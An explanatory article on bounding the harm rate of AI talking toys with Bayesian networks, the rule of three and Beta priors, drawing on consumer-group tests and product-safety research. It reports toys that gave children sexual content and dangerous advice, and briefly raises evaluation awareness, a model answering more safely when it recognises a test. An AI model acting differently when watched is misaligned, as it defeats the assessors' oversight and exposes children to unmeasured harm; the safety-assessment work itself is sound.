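# Bounding the harm rate of an AI product with a Bayesian network when tests are few and the number in use is unknown

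## The question and the parts of the calculation

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Product-safety researchers have proposed using such networks to estimate how much harm a product does when records of past injuries are missing. Products that contain artificial intelligence raise the same problem, and it is harder to solve for them because their output varies between uses and a short test covers little of what they can produce.

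An assessor working for a regulator, a retailer or a manufacturer must estimate how much harm a product already on sale is likely to cause in a year. The assessor has a few hundred test results, no incident records and no sales figure. The absence of incident records is weak evidence of safety by itself. Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2020) point out in *Product risk assessment* that a lack of incident data may reflect a lack of reporting rather than a lack of incidents. The assessor can hope to produce a probability distribution for the harm, or at least an upper bound, meaning a value that the unknown rate is below with a stated probability, under stated assumptions.

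### Published tests of AI toys

Assessors are in roughly this position with talking toys run by language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group. The group bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. Researchers asked the toys where to find knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, both in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. All three toys tended to deflect the mature topics in the brief exchanges. In the long conversations, Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, discussed graphic sexual subjects and introduced some of them itself. The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, and Murray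 and colleagues call the published responses "simply a sample".

That exercise tested three toys. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of conversations held with each toy, and spoken conversations are slow to collect. A tester would need 100 hours to hold 600 ten-minute conversations.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers three toys, one of which was also in the PIRG tests. Researchers at the organisation, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13 and combined set questions with free play. They rated 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children. The key findings do not state how many outputs were rated, which an assessor needs to know because 27 out of 100 leaves far more uncertainty than 270 out of 1,000. The "inappropriate" category includes unsafe roleplay and poor personal boundaries as well as self-harm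 and risky advice, so an assessor who cares only about physical danger could not use the figure as it stands.

In a poll by the same organisation, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, while 33% were unsure. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report, which may well be right, but its test and poll percentages measure different things. The test percentage is a share of outputs given to adult testers, who partly chose their questions to find problems, while the poll percentage is a share of families who noticed at least one bad remark. The poll percentage may be lower because children seldom raise the subjects that the testers raised, or because parents are seldom listening, and the poll data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

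PIRG ran a second round of tests on seven toys in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and that their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma, the worst performer a year earlier, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. A test result therefore describes a toy as it was on the day of the test, and the manufacturer may have made it safer or less safe since.

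The market is also much larger than the tested sample. Daily Voice reports that Amazon's US site lists more than 50 AI toys. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products the watchdog flagged. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported a wider removal with strict screening of future products. Neither removal affects the toys that families already own, so a retailer or regulator deciding whether to warn those families still needs an estimate of the harm.

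### Definitions

The calculation starts from a unit of use, which safety engineers call a *demand*: one occasion on which the product could fail. For a talking toy, one conversation is a convenient choice. However, the PIRG researchers found that safeguards weakened as conversations lengthened, so an hour of talk and a one-minute exchange carry different risks even though each counts as one demand. Counting single replies would not solve this problem, because a reply late in a long conversation is riskier than the toy's first reply.

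A *failure* is an output of a kind the assessor has defined as dangerous, whether or not anyone is hurt. The *failure rate* is the probability of a failure per demand. In one of the Common Sense Media tests, a tester using an account with a stated age of 8 told Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot's suggestions included the roof and a window. Most assessors would call that a failure, even though nobody was hurt. For harm to follow, a child would have to receive the same answer and act on it without an adult stepping in.

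Other cases are harder to classify. When a researcher asked Kumma where to find knives, the bear named a kitchen drawer and a knife block and said a child should ask an adult for help. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the assessor's definition. Assessors therefore have to define failure before they count, because two of them could report different failure rates from the same transcripts.

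A *control* is anything that can stop a failure from causing harm, such as a filter or a supervising adult. *Exposure* is the number of demands that a user or unit generates over a stated period, and *deployed volume* is the number of copies, units or accounts in use. Both differ from sales, since a toy left in a cupboard generates no demands and one shared by two siblings may generate twice as many as the manufacturer expected.

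### An invented toy, and the difference between a rate and a count

The worked example uses one invented product, a soft toy with a microphone, a speaker and a language model. Every number in the table is also invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Test conversations | 600, with no failures |
| of which ordinary play | 500 |
| of which dangerous or intimate subjects | 80 |
| of which deliberate provocation | 20 |
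| Exposure | 200 conversations per toy per year |
| Control | stops half of failures from causing harm |
| Chance of harm from an uncontrolled failure | 1% |
| Deployed volume | between 5,000 and 500,000 toys |

The *harm rate* is the expected number of harms per demand, per user or per unit per year, and its unit always needs stating. The *harm count* is the total number of harms across all copies in use over a stated period. For the invented toy:

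harm rate per toy per year = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that the control misses × chance of harm from an uncontrolled failure

expected harm count per year = deployed volume × harm rate per toy per year

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the toy fails in one conversation in 1,000. The harm rate is then 200 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001 harms per toy per year, or one harm for every 1,000 toys. With 5,000 toys in use the expected harm count is 5 a year. With 500,000 it is 500. (The invented values 200, 0.5 and 0.01 multiply to exactly 1, so for this toy the harm rate per toy per year always has the same numerical value as the failure rate per conversation. Nothing deeper lies behind this.)

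A parent choosing a present needs the harm rate per toy, which does not depend on how many other families own one. A regulator considering a recall may care more about the harm count, and estimates of that count vary a hundredfold because the number of toys sold is unknown.

The 600 tests without a failure leave the toy's failure rate uncertain. Three toys hold that many conversations in a year, while all the toys in use hold between 1 million and 100 million. A toy that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations would still pass 600 independent tests without a failure about 55% of the time (0.999^600).

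### How a Bayesian network updates

The formula above needs a single number for each quantity, but the assessor does not have one for most of them. A Bayesian network lets the assessor enter a probability distribution for each unknown quantity instead, called the *prior*, and then revises it using the evidence to give the *posterior*.

In *A causal Bayesian network approach for consumer product safety and risk assessment*, a report for the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2021) illustrate the mechanism with three variables: whether a product has defects, whether anyone tested it, and whether testing found defects. An arrow runs from the product's defects to testing, because in this example defective products are more likely to be tested. Arrows run from both of these to the test's findings, because a tester can find a defect only if it exists and the test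 takes place.

The tables hold the following numbers. The product has a defect with probability 0.3. A defective product undergoes testing with probability 0.8, and a sound one with probability 0.6. Testing reveals an existing defect with probability 0.8 and never reports a defect in a sound product. The arrows determine how the tables combine: the probability of any full set of answers is

P(defect, tested, found) = P(defect) × P(tested | defect) × P(found | defect, tested)

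where the bar means "given".

The update uses Bayes' theorem and is easiest to follow by counting 1,000 imaginary products, of which 300 have a defect. Of the defective products, 240 go to a tester, who finds the defect in 192 and misses it in 48. The other 60 never reach a tester. If the assessor learns only that nobody has found a defect in a particular product, that rules out the 192 and leaves 808 products, of which 48 + 60 = 108 are defective. The probability that this product has a defect therefore falls from 30% to 108/808, or about 13%.

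In the same tables, the probability of a defect also depends on why no defect was reported. Of the 808 products with no reported defect, 340 never went to a tester. If the assessor learns that testing took place and found nothing, only the other 468 remain, and the probability of a defect falls further, to 48/468, or about 10%. If the assessor learns that no testing took place, the probability is 60/340, or about 18%. This is still below the original 30% because testers in this example are more likely to pick defective products, so not being picked is mild evidence that a product is sound. An assessor who believed that testers chose products at random would change only the table for that choice, and the probability for an untested product would return to 30%.

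The network for the invented toy works the same way, but most of its variables are continuous, so distributions and formulas replace the small tables. An arrow runs from the failure rate to the test results because the failure rate produces the results. Inference can run against the arrow, so 600 clean conversations make high failure rates less probable. Other arrows run from the failure rate, the exposure, the control, the chance of harm and the deployed volume to the harm count. Hunte and colleagues build their 2020 network from much the same parts, and apply it to a teddy bear and to a new kettle with no test data and an unknown number in use.

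Evidence in such a network revises only the variables it bears on. In the simplest version of the toy's network, the test results carry no information about how many toys are in use, so the posterior for deployed volume is identical to the prior the assessor entered. Incident records would change this. Three reported injuries could come from a few thousand toys that fail often or from many toys that fail rarely, so the network would revise its estimates of volume and failure rate together. Without such records, much of the answer comes directly from the assessor's own estimates.

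### The argument in five premises

The step from 600 clean conversations to a statement about harm in people's homes rests on five premises.

1. The tests bound the failure rate under test conditions.
2. That rate carries over to the actual usage mix, meaning the shares of demands that fall into each kind of use and each kind of user.
3. The system behaves in use as it did under test.
4. The assessor can estimate exposure and deployed volume.
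5. The assessor can quantify the steps from failure to harm.

If all five hold, the network's distribution for the harm count deserves some trust. They can fail separately and for different reasons.

Establishing the first premise requires enough conversations that are not near-copies of one another, and a reliable *grader*, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

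The usage mix depends on what children do. The invented testers followed a plan of 500 conversations on ordinary play, 80 on dangerous or intimate subjects and 20 on provocation, but children need not talk in those proportions. Tests can be harsher or milder than ordinary use. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to bring up the sexual term that set off one of Kumma's explicit conversations, which suggests that their tests were harsher on that point. Tests may be milder in other ways, because an adult tester does not mumble, repeat a question thirty times or talk to a toy every evening for a year, as a child might.

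The third premise can fail even if the usage mix is right, because the same words may get a different response outside the test. The manufacturer may have updated the software since the test. Owners of Kumma could switch the bear to a different language model through a web page, and its most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a non-default model. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, could also lead it to give safer responses to an assessor than to a child. Departures from the second and third premises both contribute to the *test-to-use gap*, the factor by which the failure rate in use differs from the rate measured in tests.

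Exposure and volume are facts that somebody could in principle look up. The manufacturer of a toy that needs an internet connection probably knows how many are active, even if the assessor does not. The steps from failure to harm are harder to determine, because they depend on what a child does next and on whether the control works when it is needed. Common Sense Media describe a toy called Bondu that flagged a tester's statements about self-harm for parents to review, then in the next exchange gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging anything. An assessor who had seen only the first exchange might have rated that control highly.

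Because the quantities multiply, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If the invented toy fails ten times as often in homes as in the laboratory, or if ten times as many toys are in use, the expected harm count is ten times as high. More testing does not reduce all of these errors equally. Another 5,400 clean conversations in the same proportions would lower the bound on the failure rate under test conditions roughly tenfold, but would provide no information about how children talk to the toy or how many of them own one.

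## The product-safety network this approach comes from

Hunte, Neil and Fenton designed their Bayesian network to overcome the limits of a method European regulators already used, which multiplied uncertain probabilities. The method was named after RAPEX, the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products.

### RAPEX and its limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018) sets out the method in three steps. First, the assessor writes an injury scenario, which describes step by step how the product hurts someone, and rates the injury on a four-level scale whose top level is death or serious permanent disability. Second, the assessor estimates the probability of the scenario. Third, the assessor uses a table to combine severity and probability into a risk level of low, medium, high or serious. If a product has several scenarios,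 its risk level is the highest among them.

Hunte and colleagues illustrate the probability step with an axe. The axe breaks with probability 1/100, the broken part hits the user's body with probability 1/10, and it hits the head with probability 1/10:

probability of injury = 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The chain doesn't include how often the axe is used. If 1 in 10,000 is the chance of a head injury in one afternoon of chopping, a person who chops wood on 200 afternoons runs a risk of about 2%. If it is the chance over the axe's whole life, the 1/100 already includes frequency of use but doesn't list it separately, so the assessor cannot adjust the estimate for light and heavy users.

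RAPEX also uses a single number for each link in the chain. To account for uncertainty, the assessor does a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with a lower and a higher value for each quantity to see whether the risk level changes. This gives a range but doesn't show how probable the values within it are. Hunte and colleagues add that RAPEX cannot handle new products with little or no relevant history.

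The official guidance is more careful about missing data than that criticism suggests. The European Commission warns that a small number of accidents, or none, "should not be taken as a presumption of low risk", and advises assessors to draw on experience with similar products. But the guidance has no rule for turning that experience into a probability.

### Earlier networks

Fenton and Neil had faced the same difficulty in nuclear engineering. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1997), Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues modelled how an assessor decides whether to license safety software for a nuclear plant. Their network covered only the early design documents. Much of its evidence was indirect, such as the designers' reputation, their record with similar systems and the commercial pressure on the manufacturer.

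The network had separate variables for how well the manufacturer had checked its work and how good the checking looked in its reports, because such reports nearly always look good. In one worked example, Fenton and colleagues began with a 29% probability that the specification was "unsatisfactory". A poor-looking report raised this to 57%, while a good-looking one lowered it only to 18%.

These probabilities came from one assessor's experience. The largest table needed 810 entries, and the team had not finished it when they published. Fenton and colleagues also described "very hard problems" in finding out whether a completed network would predict how real systems behave.

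The case for accepting such judgements is that the alternative data are often poor too. Fenton and Neil (2006), in *Comment*, pointed out that failure data for safety-critical systems can be scarce because the systems are new or failures are rare. Any existing data may come from different systems or conditions and be only partly relevant.

The consumer version began as a doctoral project. According to Queen Mary University of London, Joshua Hunte had already built a prototype when the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards awarded the group an initial £9,999 to develop it from October 2020. Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2022), in *Product safety idioms*, later described "idioms", small network fragments that an assessor can reuse across products. They argue that these fragments are enough to build full models for a wide range of products, even with few or no test results.

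### The variables, from test results to units in use

The 2020 network starts with test results: the number of demands tested and the number of failures seen. ("Hazard" is the authors' word for a failure, such as a teddy bear's eye coming loose.) In one example a product fails once in 2,000 test demands, and the network returns a mean failure rate of 0.001. That is twice the observed proportion, 1/2,000 or 0.0005. The figure fits a prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, for which the posterior mean is

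(failures + 1) / (tests + 2) = 2 / 2,002 ≈ 0.001

A variable called "testing strategy" then links the failure rate in tests to the failure rate in normal use. If the assessor labels the testing "typical of normal use", the two rates are the same. If the assessor labels it "poor", the mean failure rate in normal use rises from 0.001 to 0.02, while the rate in tests stays at 0.001. This increase comes from a table that Hunte and colleagues wrote themselves. They attribute it to Bayesian inference, but the inference only applies the table. The factor of 20 is their judgement of how much higher the failure rate is in normal use than in poor tests, and they cite no measurements for it.

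The invented talking toy shows how much that label can change the result. Under the same flat prior, its 600 clean conversations give a mean failure rate of 1/602, or about 0.0017. With 5,000 toys in use, the expected harm count is about 8 a year. If an assessor judged the testing poor and applied the same factor of 20, the expected count would rise to about 166 with no new observations. An assessor who thought the testing was neither typical nor poor would have to invent a factor in between. Including the variable still improves on RAPEX, which has no set place to record doubts about the tests.

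To adjust the failure rate further, the assessor enters how long the manufacturer has been in business, its country's safety record for that kind of product, its customer satisfaction rating and whether the design has changed. These are weak clues to the safety of any one product. They could be weaker still for a talking toy, since a firm with a long record in soft toys may have bought its language model from another company.

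The next group of variables describes how people use the product. The assessor enters the share of people who use it as intended, the shares who depart from its instructions in minor and major ways, the number of demands, and the years in use. The network combines these with the failure rate to calculate the probability that a given unit fails at least once. Hunte and colleagues also allow for wear, because tests on new products will underestimate the failure rate of old ones.

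The 2020 paper gives a smoke alarm and a supervising parent as examples of controls. If the control does not work, the failure causes a major or minor injury with probabilities the assessor supplies. Multiplying the resulting probability of injury by the number of units gives the expected number of people hurt.

The network then converts the injury probabilities into a risk level from "very low" to "very high", compares that level with the product's usefulness, and indicates whether the government should step in. The boundaries between risk levels are also judgements.

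### The teddy bear

Hunte and colleagues apply the network to a toy bear whose eye could come off and injure a child under three who swallows it. The European Commission also uses this kind of hazard as an example. Hunte and colleagues assume one failure in 5,000 test demands, testing typical of normal use, a maker with a good record and 20,000 bears. An uncontrolled failure causes a major injury with probability 0.1 and a minor one with probability 0.2.

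In the heavy-use scenario, a child uses the bear 4,000 times in a year and no parent intervenes. The flat prior gives a mean failure rate of about 0.0004, and at exactly that rate the bear would fail at least once with probability 0.80. The rate is uncertain, however, and averaging over its distribution lowers the probability to about 0.69. (The probability cannot exceed 1, so failure rates above the mean raise it less than rates below the mean reduce it.) The rest is multiplication:

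0.69 × 0.1 = 0.069 major injuries per bear

0.069 × 20,000 ≈ 1,380 major injuries

The published values are 0.07 and 1,387, with 2,773 minor injuries. The network rates the risk "very high" and recommends an intervention such as a recall.

In the light-use scenario, the child uses the bear 200 times and a parent intervenes with probability 0.8. The probability of at least one failure falls to about 0.075. A hand calculation gives 0.075 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.0015 major injuries per bear, or 30 in all. Hunte and colleagues report 35 major and 68 minor injuries, a risk between "low" and "very low", and no recall.

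The same bear with the same test results therefore gets opposite recommendations depending on how often it is used. This shows how much frequency of use, which RAPEX ignores, can matter. But a regulator must still make a single decision, because a recall applies to every household that owns the bear. If a tenth of the bears were in heavy-use homes and the rest in light-use homes, the expected number of major injuries would be about 0.1 × 1,387 + 0.9 × 35, or 170. The network can represent such a mixture, and a real assessment would need one.

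RAPEX rates the bear "serious" in both scenarios. Because RAPEX has no input for the number of uses, Hunte and colleagues gave it the injury probabilities that their own network had calculated, so the comparison tests only the final step, from probability to risk level. They explain the disagreement over light use by noting that the network also counts minor injuries. That explanation is hard to follow, because counting more injuries cannot make a product safer. A likelier explanation is that the two methods set different thresholds between risk levels, and many regulators would hesitate to call 35 children with blocked airways a low risk.

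### The kettle with no tests and no sales figure

The second product, an uncertified kettle that might start a fire, is closer to the talking-toy problem. Nobody has reported an injury. Hunte and colleagues fill the gaps as follows.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | one failure in 2,000–2,500 demands | three similar kettles |
| Manner of use | 90% as intended | similar kettles |
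| Kettles in use | 50,000–100,000 | similar kettles |
| Uses per kettle | 100 on average | assumed |
| Chance that the control works | 0.5 | assumed |
| Chance of injury from an uncontrolled failure | 0.1 major, 0.2 minor | assumed |
| Maker | four years in business, poor national safety record, low customer satisfaction | known about this kettle |

The network returns a mean failure rate of 0.001 per use. Over 100 uses, the kettle fails with probability 0.1. The remaining steps follow directly:

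0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 probability of a major injury per kettle

0.005 × 75,000 = 375 major injuries

where 75,000 is the midpoint of the assumed range. The same steps give 750 minor injuries. The network rates the risk "very high" and recommends intervention.

None of the quantities in this multiplication was measured on the kettle itself. The only facts about it concern its maker, and they seem to have had little effect. The borrowed test results alone would give a failure probability of about 0.08 over 100 uses, and the maker's poor record and the expected misuse together raised that by roughly a fifth. The estimate therefore mainly describes similar kettles, and its accuracy depends on how closely this kettle resembles them. An uncertified kettle could well be worse than the three that were tested.

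The assumed inputs affect the result as much as the borrowed ones. A household that boils a kettle twice a day reaches 100 uses in under two months and 730 in a year. At 730 uses, the probability of at least one failure would rise from 0.1 to more than 0.4, and the expected injuries would rise with it.

### One reported injury

Hunte and colleagues then consider a version of the kettle with one reported major injury. The risk level is now "very low", and the network recommends no intervention. The probability of a major injury is 0.00004 rather than 0.005, which is 125 times lower. They note that the method recommends intervening on the kettle with no reported injuries but not on the kettle with one, and they attribute the difference to prior and process information.

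The maker is better in this version. It has been in business for more than 20 years, comes from a country with a very good safety record, has a very high satisfaction rating and has made major improvements to the design. But the authors also seem to have changed how they entered the injury data, treating the one report as the true total of major injuries. The paper describes the risk as very low "when the number of product instances causing a major injury is 1", and gives an expected number only for minor injuries.

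The printed figures support this reading. Suppose that 75,000 kettles, used 100 times each, caused exactly one major injury. That is 7.5 million uses. Since a failure leads to a major injury one time in 20 (0.5 × 0.1), the single injury is worth about as much evidence as one failure in 375,000 tests. Adding this to the borrowed result of one failure in about 2,250 tests, under the same flat prior, gives a mean failure rate of

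(1 + 1 + 1) / (2,250 + 375,000) ≈ 0.000008 per use

From there the probability of a major injury comes to 0.00004 and the expected number of minor injuries to 6, both as printed. Letting the number of kettles vary between 50,000 and 100,000 also reproduces the printed probabilities of a minor injury (0.00009) and of a failure during use (0.0009). The calculation uses no information about the maker, so the injury count alone is enough to explain the whole fall. How much the information about the maker contributed remains uncertain, because Hunte and colleagues published no run in which only that information or only the injury count changed.

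The paper gives the failure rate as 0.00009 per use, but 100 uses at that rate would produce a failure with probability 0.009, ten times the printed 0.0009. The injury probabilities are consistent with 0.0009, so the failure rate is probably missing a zero and should be 0.000009. The other possibility is that the network also revised the number of uses from 100 down to about 10, which would be implausible for a kettle.

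The version without reports, by contrast, appears to include no injury count at all, so the 375 injuries are the product of the other inputs. Entering zero as the true total would have cut the expected number to about 2 by the same arithmetic, and the kettle from the poor manufacturer would presumably have looked safe too. The recommendations therefore seem to be opposite because the analysis treats no reports as missing information but one report as a complete record.

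A more consistent treatment would include a reporting probability, the chance that an injury reaches the regulator's records. If this probability were 1%, one report would suggest about 100 injuries. Combining the report with the borrowed test results would give an expected total of about 190 injuries, compared with about 125 if there were no reports. The kettle with a reported injury would then be rated more dangerous than the one without, as it should be when nothing else differs.

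### Evidence for the network and the case for using it

Hunte and colleagues state in their 2021 summary for the regulator that the network gives results similar to those of RAPEX where relevant data exist. Even without the disagreement over the teddy bear, agreement with RAPEX would be limited evidence, because RAPEX results are also estimates. A stronger test would compare the predicted number of injuries with the number that later occurred, but neither the 2020 paper nor the summary contains such a comparison. In *A hybrid Bayesian network for medical device risk assessment and management* (2022), the same researchers did check a later network for medical devices against real-world data, using a defibrillator as the example. Defibrillators are closely monitored, so that check is little evidence of how well the approach works for a kettle or a toy with no records.

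Fenton and Neil are directors of Agena, which sells the software the team used to build the network and helped fund the work. Hunte and colleagues disclose the directorships. This commercial interest is a reason to want an outside comparison before accepting that the network is better than its rivals, but not a reason to doubt the arithmetic, most of which a reader can repeat by hand.

Regulators have shown interest in the network but have not yet adopted it. Britain's replacement for the RAPEX guidelines, *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), cites the journal version of the network several times but keeps the step-by-step harm scenario. It also lists the number of people exposed among the facts an assessor should look for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) cites "good experience" with the old guidelines as a reason to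 carry their approach over to Safety Gate, the successor to RAPEX. *Application of Bayesian Networks in Consumer Product Safety and Risk Assessment* (Shi, 2025), a paper from a standards institute in Shanghai, proposes Bayesian networks as an improvement on the RAPEX table.

Hunte and colleagues mainly argue that a regulator has to decide about the kettle whether or not anyone has tested it. They say that their network gives an "auditable" assessment in such cases, meaning that another person can inspect its inputs and steps. The 1997 team had made a similar point about their unfinished model, which they thought useful if it exposed an assessor's assumptions for other experts to dispute.

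The kettle example unintentionally supports this. The paper lists its inputs, so a reader can find the injury count that drives the result and replace it with a more plausible one. That would be impossible if an official had simply declared the kettle safe. Listing the inputs helps only if people make such checks. An official who saw only the final figure of 375 injuries could easily mistake it for a finding about the kettle, when it came almost entirely from data on other kettles and from assumptions.

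## Bounding a failure rate from a few tests

The assessor of the invented talking toy has tests of the product itself, which Hunte and colleagues lacked for the kettle. The toy held 600 conversations without a failure. The upper bound this record supports on the failure rate depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. The arithmetic assumes that the conversations were independent, that the grader made no mistakes, and that the toy was equally likely to fail in each conversation. Repeated prompts and grading errors weaken all the resulting bounds.

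### The rule of three

If the toy fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)^n. To get a bound, the assessor finds the rate U at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 600 this gives U = 0.00498, or about one failure in 200 conversations. A toy with a failure rate above U would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 600 tests. U is called the 95% upper confidence bound.

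Taking logarithms shows that U is about 3/n when U is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U. This is the "rule of three", and for the toy it gives 3/600 = 0.005. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives a 99% confidence bound of about 0.0077.

Doctors have long used the rule to bound the rate of side effects that did not appear in a drug trial, and AI researchers now apply the same calculation. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn plain descriptions into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, so the paper puts its failure rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, for cases drawn from the same mixture. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation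 to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gave no harmful response to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be 0.57%, or one in 174.

The 95% is the probability that a toy with a failure rate of U would fail at least one of the 600 tests. The probability that this toy's failure rate is below U is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior.

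Treating the bound as an estimate can also make a harm look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes this happening with some side effects found only after a drug went on sale, because regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign their frequencies. At the toy's upper bound, 5,000 toys would cause about 25 harms a year, but the tests give no reason to think that 25 is the likely number.

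The 600 clean tests still cannot rule out a toy that gives most of its owners a dangerous answer each year. At a failure rate of one in 200 conversations, which the bound allows, a child who has 200 conversations a year with the toy has a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.995^200).

Going from one demand to many is even harder when partial progress carries over. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several stages. In one example, a dangerous task has four stages and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, the same bound holds for only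 10 attempts. A toy that remembers earlier conversations could resemble the second case, because a child's persistence on Monday might still affect it on Tuesday.

### Adding a prior

A Bayesian network needs a full probability distribution for the failure rate, and the usual choice is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density at a rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its convenience is that updating only takes addition. After k failures in n tests, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + k, β + n − k) posterior, with mean

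(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The parameters therefore act like imaginary failures and passes that the assessor adds to the real ones. Assessors who claim to know nothing commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is the flat prior from the teddy bear example. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1, and statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whichever scale they use to measure the rate.

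| Prior | Posterior after 600 clean tests | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 601) | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 600.5) | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

Both rows are based on the same tests, but changing the prior lowers the upper bound by more than a third and halves the mean. The expected number of harms from 5,000 toys therefore falls from about 8 a year to about 4.

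Neither prior represents ignorance very well. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1% to a failure rate below one in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Both give even odds that the toy fails in more than half its conversations, which hardly anyone would believe of a toy on sale. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed for driver-assistance systems. They found no standard method for turning expert knowledge into a prior, and recommended a flat one until such a method exists. That is a reasonable convention for comparing products because it treats every manufacturer the same, but the resulting probability may still be wrong for any particular product.

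It may seem that 600 tests should outweigh any reasonable prior. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this. For a prior worth two imaginary tests, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, and the prior's weight is 2/(n + 2). With 600 tests that is only 0.3%. But the toy's observed failure rate is zero, so its entire posterior mean comes from the prior's small share:

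posterior mean = 2/602 × prior mean

A prior mean of 0.5 gives 0.0017, while a prior mean of 0.1 gives 0.0003. The expected number of harms changes fivefold too.

The standard example in software safety uses more tests. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor can then claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. They assume that the grader reports a failure if and only if one occurs, and that the tests arise with the same probabilities as demands in real use. The figure of 4,602 comes from a uniform prior, which counts as one extra clean test, so the classical formula requires 4,603. At ten minutes a conversation, a tester would need about 770 hours to run as many tests on the toy.

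A single failure would roughly double the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the closely related claim that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, supporting this claim also takes 4,602 tests if none fail, but 9,229 if one does. Under the classical method, the tester cannot simply continue after a failure because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending the test would give a bad product another chance to pass by luck.

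### Splitting the tests by kind of use

An assessor may suspect that the toy is more likely to fail when a child provokes it than during ordinary play. The assessor could then give each kind of conversation its own failure rate, with its own uniform prior, and average the rates, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The shares of use below are invented, like the test counts.

| Kind of conversation | Clean tests | Share of use | Mean failure rate | Contribution to average |
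|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 500 | 90% | 1/502 = 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| Dangerous or intimate subjects | 80 | 8% | 1/82 = 0.0122 | 0.0010 |
| Deliberate provocation | 20 | 2% | 1/22 = 0.0455 | 0.0009 |
| All | 600 | 100% | | 0.0037 |

The average is 0.0037, more than double the 0.0017 that the assessor gets by pooling all 600 tests. For 5,000 toys, this raises the expected number of harms from about 8 a year to about 18, without any new test data.

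The increase occurs because each uniform prior adds one imaginary failure, so splitting the tests three ways adds three, and an imaginary failure has much more effect among 20 tests than among 600. Finer splits raise the mean further. If the assessor divided the tests into 30 equally common topics with 20 tests each, the mean failure rate would be 1/22, or 4.5%, after 600 conversations with no failures. The same problem occurs with the Jeffreys prior, where splitting the toy's tests three ways raises the mean failure rate from 0.0008 to 0.0019.

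Pooling also relies on an assumption, because the pooled rate is right for the expected mix of use only if the toy is equally likely to fail in every kind of conversation, or if the testers used the same mix as children do. Separate priors imply that 500 clean conversations about play provide no evidence about how the toy handles provocation. Most assessors would believe that the failure rates for different kinds of conversation are related but not equal.

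An assessor who thinks the harm rates for different kinds of conversation are related could use a hierarchical model, in which those rates come from a shared distribution. Clean results in one group then somewhat lower the expected rate in the others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method of this type and uses the simple Beta calculation only within a single domain. The assessor must still decide how similar the groups are, and 20 clean tests of provocation give little evidence about that.

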